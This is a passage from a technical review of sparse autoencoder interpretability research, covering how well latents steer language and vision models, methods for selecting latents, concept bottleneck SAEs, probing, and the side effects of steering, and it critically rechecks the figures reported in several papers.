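Value-like latents had structured effects more often, but even their effects rarely had a single consistent direction. Removing a latent for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on what kind of word fits next.

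These counts probably understate how many latents could steer. Hoang and colleagues required only that each effect be greater than zero, so a latent that barely affects the output counts as much as an important one, and the 12,900 ReLU latents selected for one type of fact probably include many that do little by themselves. They also removed latents at their natural strength, whereas steering makes a much larger change, which may override the context and have a more uniform effect. A latent can also affect different tokens on different prompts and still express one concept.

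The result for pointer-like latents is partly due to how Hoang and colleagues chose them. A latent that is active on almost every example, whatever the answer, is unlikely to favour the same answer each time. Still, the experiment shows that a latent can be important to a task without pushing the output in a fixed direction, at least in one middle layer of one model.

### Latents that steer but resist naming

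A latent can also have a clear effect even though the text that activates it suggests a poor name or none, as with the latent that promotes words about reputation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes the model write about war. Its role is clear only from its inputs and outputs together, because it promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who searched input-based names for a latent to steer toward war would miss it.

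Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how often such names predict a latent's effect by steering with thousands of latents. For each one, a judge read its description and chose the best match from three sets of generated text, one from steering with that latent and two from steering with random others. For SAEs on Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly about 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating text, and about 57% with descriptions based on the tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes. Chance is 33%. Names based on inputs therefore carry some information about effects, but often not enough for the judge to pick the right text.

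The usual method names a latent by describing the text that activates it, so it cannot name a latent that never fires on the test data. Such a latent still has a decoder direction, so steering with it may have an effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described what such latents promote and used the descriptions to find inputs that activated some of them, so those latents had only seemed dead.

Other latents are hard to name because their meaning depends on the passage. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire often and seem to track what a passage is about. A language model described one of them as responding to violence, death or other negative events when given five examples from the same context, but could only offer something like "a specific concept within a broader category" when the examples came from different contexts. Yet steering with these latents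 seemed to make the model bring up the specific concept relevant to each context. The paper cautions that they may instead represent something abstract that people can't interpret.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports the most extreme cases, which involve pairs of features that point in opposite directions. In every pair it measured, a latent matched the feature perfectly and steered strongly, but its activation was useless for detecting when the feature was present. The paper traces such failures to encoders that pass only positive values. An interpretability score would not show that these latents could steer.

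## Choosing better latents and rebuilding the dictionary

Some latents can steer well even when most in the dictionary steer badly, so several teams have looked for quick ways to find the good ones without changing the SAE. Kulkarni and colleagues instead deleted the worst-scoring latents from the dictionary and added new units for concepts chosen in advance.

### Filtering by output score

The output score takes little compute, so it is practical as a first screen. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, where a judge rates how well steered answers express the concept, address the request and read fluently. They dropped every latent whose output score fell below a threshold and averaged the AxBench scores of the rest.

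| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| *SAE score published with AxBench* | *0.191* | *0.140* |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement for their filtered latents over the scores that Wu and colleagues published. With the strictest filter, the score is 2.9 times the published one at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31, but only 1.9 and 1.2 times the score from their own unfiltered run. Most of the reported gain at layer 31 was therefore present before filtering.

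That part of the gain must come from differences in procedure, such as the judge and the order of averaging. The choice of instructions may also have helped. Wu and colleagues used general user requests, whereas Arad and colleagues matched the instructions to the type of concept, such as maths problems for a mathematical concept. A model can include a concept in its answer more easily when the question is about a similar subject.

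The filter itself seems to help. At layer 31, the average rises with every increase in the threshold. At layer 20, it falls between 0.001 and 0.01 and then jumps at 0.1, which suggests the averages are noisy. The test that counted promoted tokens in short continuations also supports the filter, because removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference.

Arad and colleagues also say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but two other methods scored higher. The SAEs reach 87% of ReFT-r1's score of 0.630 and 70% of the 0.777 scored by LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations on example answers.

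### Concepts that disappear with their latents

AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so dropping a latent also drops its concept from the average. The filtered SAE score therefore covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and the other trained methods cover all 500 concepts in a layer.

If the strictest filter at layer 20 keeps 150 of the 500 latents, with an average of 0.546, the other 350 must average about 0.18 for the overall average to be 0.293. Filtering identifies which latents to use but doesn't improve any of them, so someone who needs one of the other 350 concepts is no better off than before.

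Selection is therefore most useful when several latents could represent the same concept, or when the user can use another method, such as prompting, for concepts without a good latent. To measure this benefit, researchers could keep all 500 concepts, let each selection method choose among several candidate latents per concept, and count a concept with no acceptable latent as a failure.

### Change in token confidence

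The output score relies on the logit lens to list the tokens that a latent should promote. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no such list. They give the model the opening "From my experience," and compare its next-token probabilities with and without a strong edit to one latent. If p is the set of probabilities, *token confidence* is the negative average logarithm of the k largest:

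$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} \ln p_j$$

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{edited}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

They keep the latents with the largest changes in either direction.

Wang and colleagues state that a lower $C_k$ means a sharper distribution, with more of the probability on the leading tokens, but this isn't always true. With two tokens that each have a probability of 0.5, $C_2$ is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the distribution is sharper, but $C_2$ rises to 1.20 because the logarithm of the small probability dominates the average.

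The error does no harm in practice. Their experiments use k = 1, where a lower value does mean a higher probability for the leading token. $C_1$ is 0.69 for the even distribution and 0.11 for the sharp one. They also take latents from both ends of the ranking, so the direction of the scale doesn't affect which latents they consider.

With k at 1, the measure is the change in the logarithm of the highest token probability, regardless of which token has it. A latent that raises a comma's probability to nearly 100% gets an extreme value, while one that replaces "I" at 20% with "crime" at 20% as the top token gets zero. The measure therefore finds latents that strongly change the highest probability, whether or not the change is related to their names.

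Even so, selected latents scored much better on AxBench than unselected ones:

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues claim that selection by token confidence improves on selection by output score by an average of 52.52%, but their reported averages imply a gain of 30%. Across the three models, the mean score is 0.260 with output score and 0.339 with token confidence. Averaging the separate gains of 41%, 37% and 13% also gives 30%.

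The larger figure is probably a difference in percentage points. Compared with using all latents, token confidence raised the scores by 128% on average and the output score raised them by 75%. The difference is about 53 points, close to the published number. This is the gap between the two methods' gains over using all latents, not the percentage by which one method's scores exceed the other's.

### Selecting and testing on the same effects

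Choosing latents by the effects of editing them, then reporting that edits to those latents work, is somewhat circular. This is harmless if the selection and evaluation tests are separate. The output score uses one prompt and one predicted token, while AxBench uses whole answers to other prompts and a judge who is not shown the token list. A good AxBench result therefore shows that a quick test predicts the result of a slower one.

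The circularity is a bigger problem when researchers choose latents using the same scores they report. Wang and colleagues did this when they tried several cut-offs for each SAE, such as one to five latents from either end of the ranking, and kept the set that steered best. They don't mention scoring that set on new answers.

This procedure could produce a large gain even with a worthless ranking. Suppose 20 of an SAE's 100 latents score 0.7 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.14. If the latents are ranked at random, and sets of the top one, two, three, four and five are tested along with the same five sizes from the bottom, the best of the ten sets scores about 0.4 on average, nearly three times the starting average. Real scores are less extreme, but many come from just five answers, so they depend heavily on chance.

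The comparison with the output score only partly corrects for this. Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of latents, but that number appears to be the one that worked best for token confidence, which could account for some of the 30% gain. Choosing the set on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half would show whether it does.

A high average for selected latents is evidence that a dictionary contains some good steering latents, but it is little evidence about how well a typical latent steers. It is also not evidence that latents with accurate names steer better, because none of these methods selects latents by how well their names fit their activations.

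### Labels that people have already written

A latent can also fail on AxBench because its description is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replaced model-written descriptions with the tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They used eleven of these forums, on subjects such as biology, law and sports.

They treat each latent as a detector for each tag. For every post, they calculate the share of tokens on which the latent fires, and the latent predicts the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best one. The match between latent and tag is a calibrated version of the F1 score, which rewards detectors that find most of the right posts and few of the wrong ones:

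$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP is the number of tagged posts the latent flags, FN the number of tagged posts it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it flags. π is the share of posts with the tag. The weight w rescales FP to what it would be if a share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag, which makes common and rare tags comparable. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary F1 score.

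Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalizes false alarms heavily. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so w is about 10. One latent finds 80 of them but also fires on 80 other posts. Another finds only 40 and fires on two others. The broader latent has a slightly higher ordinary F1 score (0.62 versus 0.56), but the more precise one has a much higher calibrated score (0.50 versus 0.16).

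They suggest that the strict setting works better because users tend to tag only the main subject of a post. A latent for Europe will therefore often fire on posts that mention Europe in passing and lack the tag. Penalizing false alarms heavily raises the threshold, so a post counts as a match only if the latent fires throughout it.

From the resulting pairs, they removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent at 20 strengths on 20 AxBench instructions. They used cross-validation to choose a strength for each latent, so they always scored a strength on answers they had not used to choose it.

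On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests, where LoRA averaged 0.602 and 0.580. A hundred random latents with their usual Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found. Prompting was still better overall, but most of its lead disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the rating for including the concept.

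In one of their samples, the model steered with the "alcohol" latent correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge's ratings give this answer a score of 1.5. In another, the model steered with the "China" latent answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer received full marks for the concept but 0 overall because it ignored the request.

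### Better labels or easier concepts

The improvement could come from more accurate labels, better latents, or concepts that are easier to write about. Easier concepts probably account for some of it, because prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't fully explain why SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating. Their argument has a weakness because the rating is capped at 2. If prompting already scored close to that maximum, it would have little room to improve on easier concepts, and the gap would shrink anyway.

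Stronger evidence comes from a test in which they used the original Neuronpedia descriptions for both groups. The latents their method had selected still steered better than random ones, so the method must find better latents as well as better labels. This held even when they left out the output score, so latents chosen purely for what activates them also steered well. The output score made only a modest difference throughout.

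Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak positive link between an SAE's average interpretability and how well it steers. The results may differ because the two measures favour different kinds of latent. A latent for a particular phrase can score high on interpretability even though the phrase is hard to work into an answer. Matching latents to Stack Exchange tags favours latents that represent topics, because the tags mostly name subjects a model can write about.

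The two studies' results also differ on sparsity. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability and steering were most clearly associated in the sparsest SAEs, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered about equally well with sparse and dense SAEs.

The results are more convincing because they tuned the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and held back layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. But they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same approach, so the success may be specific to Gemma 2 and its SAEs. The method also needs labelled text, so it can only find concepts that people have tagged.

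### Adding a latent's neighbours

When an SAE splits a concept among several latents, choosing only one may miss much of the concept. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and Zou try to recover the missing parts. They steer toward broad behaviours, such as avoiding toxic language, by editing a hundred or more latents at once.

Existing methods of this kind collect examples with and without the behaviour, rank latents by how differently they activate on the two sets, and edit the top k. Liu and colleagues start from the same ranking but choose their k latents differently. They work down from the top, and for each latent they accept, they also add its neighbours, the latents with the most similar decoder directions, provided these rank in the top 2k. They multiply each neighbour's contribution by its cosine similarity to the closest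 accepted latent, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.2 has a fifth of its normal strength.

They tested this with four ranking methods on three tasks: answering from a supplied passage that contradicts what the model has memorised, writing positive film reviews, and continuing text without toxicity. The table shows the average success rate over the four rankings, before and after adding neighbours.

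| Model | Using the passage | Positive reviews | Non-toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3 → 70.4 | 54.5 → 56.4 | 75.7 → 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.0 → 59.8 | 47.2 → 48.2 | 72.9 → 74.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.4 → 63.4 | 61.0 → 62.5 | 72.7 → 73.1 |

Success rates rose in 35 of the 36 comparisons, but usually by only one or two percentage points. The largest rise, from 80.8 to 85.3, was for non-toxic text on Llama 2 with latents ranked by average activation. Results for non-toxic text on Llama 2 call for some caution, because the model stopped producing meaningful text when Liu and colleagues edited many more latents, and meaningless text counts as non-toxic. They used only 100 latents there to avoid this problem, and the fluency score hardly changed.

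One of their arguments for the method is weak. They replaced half of a top-100 selection with random latents from slightly further down the ranking, repeated this 32 times, and found that some of the random mixtures did better than the original selection. With 32 attempts, a few would probably do better by chance even if no other ranking were better than the original.

Their control experiment is more persuasive. Replacing the neighbours with random candidates lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 points, so similarity between directions does seem to matter. It is less clear whether the neighbours are pieces of a split concept. One latent described as "medical test results and their implications" has a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a similarity of 0.44. A latent for frustration or anger has a sensible neighbour for profanity, but their similarity is only 0.20. The more similar pair has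 less related descriptions, although some of the descriptions may be wrong.

Editing so many latents also gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs. When a single named latent changes the output, its name gives the user a short description of what the edit did. An edit to a hundred latents, some with irrelevant names, is about as hard to describe as an ordinary steering vector.

### Building a concept bottleneck SAE

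No selection method can help if the dictionary has no latent for the concept that a user wants, and Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE lacked one for many concepts on their lists. They took a remedy from concept bottleneck models, which make every prediction by way of a fixed list of named concepts. Such models are certain to include the listed concepts but can't discover others. The *concept bottleneck SAE* (CB-SAE) combines the two approaches:

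1. Score every latent in a trained SAE for interpretability and steerability, add the two scores, and keep the 30,000 latents with the highest totals out of 65,536.
2. Take a list of wanted concepts and cross off those that the retained latents already cover.
3. Add a new unit for each remaining concept, and train only the new units.

For the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, the list had 4,729 concepts related to ImageNet, of which the full SAE had covered 3,445. The finished dictionary has 32,169 entries, so about 2,169 are new, and the retained latents must have covered the other 2,560 or so concepts. Pruning therefore seems to have removed every latent for nearly 900 concepts, which the new units then had to cover.

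A new encoder $E_{cb}$ turns the activation x into a list c with one number for each new concept, and a new decoder $D_{cb}$ holds a direction for each. With b as the SAE's bias, the reconstruction is

$$c = E_{cb}(x - b)$$

$$\hat{x}' = b + \sum_{i\ \text{retained}} f_i(x)\,d_i + D_{cb}\,\mathrm{top}_5(c)$$

where $\mathrm{top}_5$ keeps the five largest values and sets the others to zero. Three losses train the new units:

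- The *reconstruction loss* is the squared difference between x and $\hat{x}'$. It trains the new encoder and decoder to make up for the deleted latents.
- The *interpretability loss* trains only the encoder. A version of CLIP rates how well each concept's name fits each image, and the loss is low when the concept's unit follows those ratings. Before comparing them, the loss cubes both sets of values, so images that fit the concept strongly count for much more.
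- The *steerability loss* trains only the decoder. It passes $\hat{x}'$ back through the new encoder and compares the result with the same CLIP ratings.

Because CLIP provides the ratings, nobody has to label any images, and a user can supply any list of words.

The steerability loss measures whether the new encoder can recover a concept from the reconstructed activation. It doesn't involve LLaVA or any other downstream model, so a direction could satisfy it perfectly and still have no effect on LLaVA's answer. Kulkarni and colleagues designed it this way so that one training method would work for different tasks. Adding the loss raised steerability by only 2.9%.

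### Results, and how much pruning explains

The CB-SAE scored higher than the original SAE on every measure in all three systems:

| System | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Steering, other latents at 0 | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.203 → 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE with DINOv2 | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.177 → 0.189 |
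| UnCLIP | 0.058 → 0.092 | 0.540 → 0.594 | 0.642 → 0.659 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

Kulkarni and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The interpretability figure averages a 50% to 59% rise in CLIP-Dissect scores with an 8% to 10% rise in monosemanticity scores. The steerability figure appears to contain an error, because the two steering scores for LLaVA-MORE rose by about 7% each, but the paper gives their sum, 14.0%, as the average. With the correct average, the overall improvement in steerability is about 12%, most of it from LLaVA with CLIP.

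An average rises whenever someone deletes the values below it, so the comparison says little about the new units. Kulkarni and colleagues also report each group's scores separately for LLaVA with CLIP, which makes it possible to see where the gain comes from:

| Group | CLIP-Dissect | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|
| All latents in the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.162 |
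| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New named units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The retained latents alone have an average steerability of 0.252, slightly higher than that of the whole CB-SAE. Pruning therefore accounts for all of the gain in average steerability and nearly all of the gain in CLIP-Dissect scores. Pruning doesn't change the retained latents, so someone using the original SAE could get the same benefit by ignoring the other 35,536.

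When Kulkarni and colleagues pruned by a single score, that score improved most. Pruning by steerability alone raised the white-image steering score to 0.269, while the CLIP-Dissect interpretability score reached only 0.167. Pruning by interpretability alone gave a steering score of 0.220 and a CLIP-Dissect score of 0.233.

The new units add more than 2,000 concepts that the retained latents lacked, a benefit the averages don't show. They also steer better than the deleted latents (0.219 versus 0.162), but on average only slightly better than an ordinary latent in the original SAE. The latter comparison is somewhat unfair because the new units had to cover concepts that were hard for the SAE to learn. Some units work as intended. Raising "mansion" made LLaVA answer "mansion", and raising "glass surface" made it answer "glass". Others failed, such as "canine", which produced "computer", and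 "paper clip", which produced "pole".

The new units also seem to restore most of what pruning removed. CLIP classified ImageNet photographs with 74.1% accuracy using the original SAE's reconstructions and 73.8% using the CB-SAE's. However, classification can remain accurate even when reconstruction is imperfect, and the concept list was related to ImageNet. After pruning by steerability alone, accuracy fell to 71.0%, even with the new units.

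The method also improved the scores of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but the reported number of dead latents in the TopK case is hard to explain. Only 12,571 latents in the TopK SAE were active before pruning, yet Kulkarni and colleagues report that the CB-SAE built from it has 32,167 entries, none of them dead. If it retained 30,000 latents without changing them, at least 17,000 of those should still be dead.

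### Named units without an SAE

To test whether the new units are enough without the SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck with a unit for every concept on the list and no SAE latents. It scored 0.308 on CLIP-Dissect, well above the CB-SAE's 0.244. Its white-image steering score was 0.232, between the original SAE's 0.203 and the CB-SAE's 0.250.

They conclude that the SAE is worth keeping because the combination steers better. But the CB-SAE's average comes mostly from 30,000 latents that they chose partly by steering score, while the plain bottleneck had to include every concept on the list, however hard it was to steer toward. A fairer test would compare the best unit in each dictionary for each of the 4,729 concepts. Without that comparison, the results give little reason to prefer the CB-SAE for someone who only wants to steer toward a known list of concepts.

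The reason to keep the SAE is that the retained latents might reveal concepts nobody thought to list, which a plain bottleneck can't do.

### CLIP in both training and evaluation

The new units learn to match targets from CLIP, and CLIP-Dissect then scores them by how well their activations match CLIP's ratings. A high score therefore mainly measures how well the training worked. If CLIP wrongly rated striped fabric as a good fit for "zebra", a new unit would learn to fire on striped fabric and CLIP-Dissect would name it "zebra" with a high score, so the score would not reveal the error.

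As a precaution, Kulkarni and colleagues trained with a small version of CLIP and evaluated with a larger one. They also repeated the evaluation with other image-and-text models, including SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Across all seven models tested, the CB-SAE scored 51% to 58% higher than the original SAE.

The check shows that the result doesn't depend on one evaluator, but it only partly answers the objection. All seven models were trained to match images with text, so they may share some of CLIP's mistakes. More importantly, the scores are averages over the whole CB-SAE, and 93% of its entries are retained latents that were never trained on CLIP's ratings. Most of the improvement would remain even if the new units were no better than the rest. Scoring the new units separately with each model, or asking people to rate their names, would be a much better test.

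The steering results are less vulnerable to this problem. A separate sentence-embedding model compares LLaVA's answer with the unit's name, so a unit named "zebra" that had learned stripes would probably make LLaVA answer "stripes" and get a lower score. The new units' steering score of 0.219 is therefore better evidence of what they can do than their CLIP-Dissect score of 0.323.

### AlignSAE

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method, AlignSAE, for SAEs on language models. As Kulkarni and colleagues describe it, AlignSAE also adds supervised concepts to an SAE but doesn't prune. It uses a loss that pushes the supervised concepts and the unsupervised latents toward being perpendicular. In principle, this should reduce side effects, because moving an activation along one direction doesn't change its component along a perpendicular one. The CB-SAE has no such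 constraint, so a new unit's direction may overlap with those of the retained latents. It avoids duplication more simply, by adding only concepts that those latents don't already cover.

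## What the scores mean for practical use

Few uses need a latent that is good at everything. Four common ones make different demands:

| Use | Example | What the latent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find out what popular headlines have in common | A description good enough to suggest an idea that someone can then test |
| Detection | Flag users who ask for help with a crime | To fire whenever the concept is present, and rarely otherwise |
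| Control | Make a model's answers less biased | A predictable effect on the output, with little damage elsewhere |
| Explanation | Work out how a model arrived at a rhyme | An accurate description and a confirmed effect |

Interpretability scores are most relevant to discovery, and steerability scores to control. Neither measures whether a latent fires wherever its concept occurs, so detection has to be tested separately.

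### Detecting a known concept

The usual tool for detection is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes perform better when trained on SAE latents instead. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players, and ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B.

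For each task, the sparse autoencoder probe was a classifier trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes used the raw activations and ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

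Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task, then tests that method on new examples. This avoids the inflated scores that would come from trying many SAEs and reporting only the best result. When they added SAE probes to the options, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement under any of three kinds of poor training data, where latents had been expected to help most. The experiments varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class much rarer than the other, and gave up to half of the examples random wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes.

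An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that its baseline was too weak. Their own SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they read only the last token. When the probes used each latent's highest value across the whole text instead, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also read the whole text. These percentages may rest on very few wins, because they match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets. The paper, however, mentions 60 datasets for this test.

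A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. An ordinary interpretability test would probably miss this failure, since hardly any of the test's passages would mention living rooms in French.

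A latent can detect a concept well even if its automatic description is poor. The best latent for a task about Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a more practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants to cause harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the probes' training data. Others included the text of a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as putting that text in capitals.

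A linear probe was close to perfect even on the new prompts, and the best single latent did worse. Probes that combined five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did less well on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but not enough. After this and similar results from other groups, the team turned to other research for the time being, although it still expects SAEs to be useful in some situations.

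The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had first used latents to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts included questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have relied on question marks too. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a similar flaw could be found without an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A latent for punctuation revealed this, but so did running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text to see where it responded most.

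Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what these experiments establish about SAEs. He thinks even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better, because nothing guarantees that a classifier built from a few understandable concepts will transfer well. He thinks a fairer test would have people exclude latents they recognise as irrelevant. For example, even without examples that separate gender from occupation, someone could remove gender latents from a classifier that predicts people's occupations. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task.

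His objection affects the theory more than the practical advice. Someone who has labelled examples of a known concept should start with a linear probe. A latent is worth considering when labels are scarce, but a few labels are still needed to check whether it fires reliably.

### Changing behaviour without damaging the model

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

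Within the safe range, some latents had the effects their names suggest. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" latent from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the same change increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Turning up a latent called "gender bias awareness" raised the model's age bias score by 13%, more than the 10% increase in its gender bias score.

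The gender result was also unexpected, since a reader might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. The latent's description was based on text that activates it, and such text doesn't show whether an edit will increase or reduce bias.

The most encouraging result came from steering with a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance". At a strength of 5, this lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. The smaller changes are uncertain because the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. In a preliminary comparison, instructions in the prompt changed political answers about as much as steering did and had similar side effects.

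Later work found much more damage in some settings. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares steering toward different styles on Llama models. Without steering, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 66.1% of questions correctly. An automatic steering method reduced accuracy to 60.8% for a "concise" style, 33.3% for "emotional" and 24.7% for "educational". A 70-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern with mostly smaller losses. Prompting for the same styles did not do comparable harm, so the paper attributes the damage to how steering changes activations rather than to the styles themselves.

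The choice of tokens to edit also matters. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that steering every token of an MMLU prompt with its best baselines made the model produce fragments of web addresses instead of answers. The paper's own method had only small side effects under the same conditions. Other gains come from the SAE's design. In *AbsTopK* (2025), steering with conventional SAEs made models safer but lowered their MMLU scores, while steering with an SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive lowered them less. Both papers test their own methods, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

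A change in average accuracy can hide how many answers an edit has altered. *CorrSteer* (2025) therefore counts the answers that go from right to wrong and divides them by all those that change between right and wrong. The paper used latents to improve Gemma 2 2B's MMLU answers and compared the result with fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights:

| Method | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | Side-effect ratio |
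|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with SAE latents | 697 | 182 | 515 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,616 | 1,108 | 508 | 0.41 |

Editing latents and fine-tuning produced almost equal net gains, but fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers into wrong ones. This is good evidence that editing latents can be the more selective method. However, the comparison measures harm only on the task the edit was meant to improve, so it is weak evidence about the effects on unrelated abilities.

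Removing latents may do less damage than amplifying them. When Joseph and colleagues ablated latents that respond to misleading words in photographs, CLIP lost little accuracy on ordinary photographs. Prompting is still the stronger method for adding a concept to a language model's answers, since it outperformed SAE steering by a wide margin in AxBench.

### Repeating the demonstrations on an open model

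Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's latents, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's main findings can be reproduced on Llama 3.1 8B. It uses public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 automatically described latents.

Latents for coffee, sadness, hypothetical statements and lists fired and steered the model as their descriptions suggested. The coffee latent, in layer 18, was described as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about margaritas without steering and about coffee with it.

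Other latents had misleading descriptions. One in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff" and fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model's output used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fired on exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

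These failures come more from the names than from the latents. The "coff" latent fires on a specific string of letters and affects the same string in the output, so it would probably pass both kinds of test if it were named accurately. Its behaviour is predictable, though it wouldn't help much someone who wants to control whether a model talks about coffee.

The descriptions also did not reliably distinguish similar latents. Five latents in layer 18 had descriptions related to coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each one, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture. Only the café latent responded most to its own terms, and chance would produce about one match in five. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Another latent, described as being about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens,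 so its description can't explain most of its activity.

Some edits had odd effects, sometimes only at particular strengths. With a steering factor of 1, a tennis latent changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at 2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. A pigeon latent made the model name the American robin at every strength tested.

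The procedure may be part of the cause. Ronge and colleagues describe an edit that adds a multiple of the latent's own activation, which would leave an inactive latent at zero. If so, steering on a prompt that doesn't mention the concept would act mainly through the start-of-text marker, where some latents, including the layer 18 coffee latent, also fire.

These examples can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose them. Ronge and colleagues reply that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people intend to rely on latents for safety. They also point out that accuracy may stay high between −5 and 5 partly because some latents have little effect there, so Anthropic's safe range shows where steering is harmless, not where it works.

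### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of the disappointing results come from tasks such as detection and steering, where a person specifies the concept in advance and needs a tool to act on it. SAEs face strong competition from probes and prompts on these tasks. They have done better when researchers are looking for unknown concepts.

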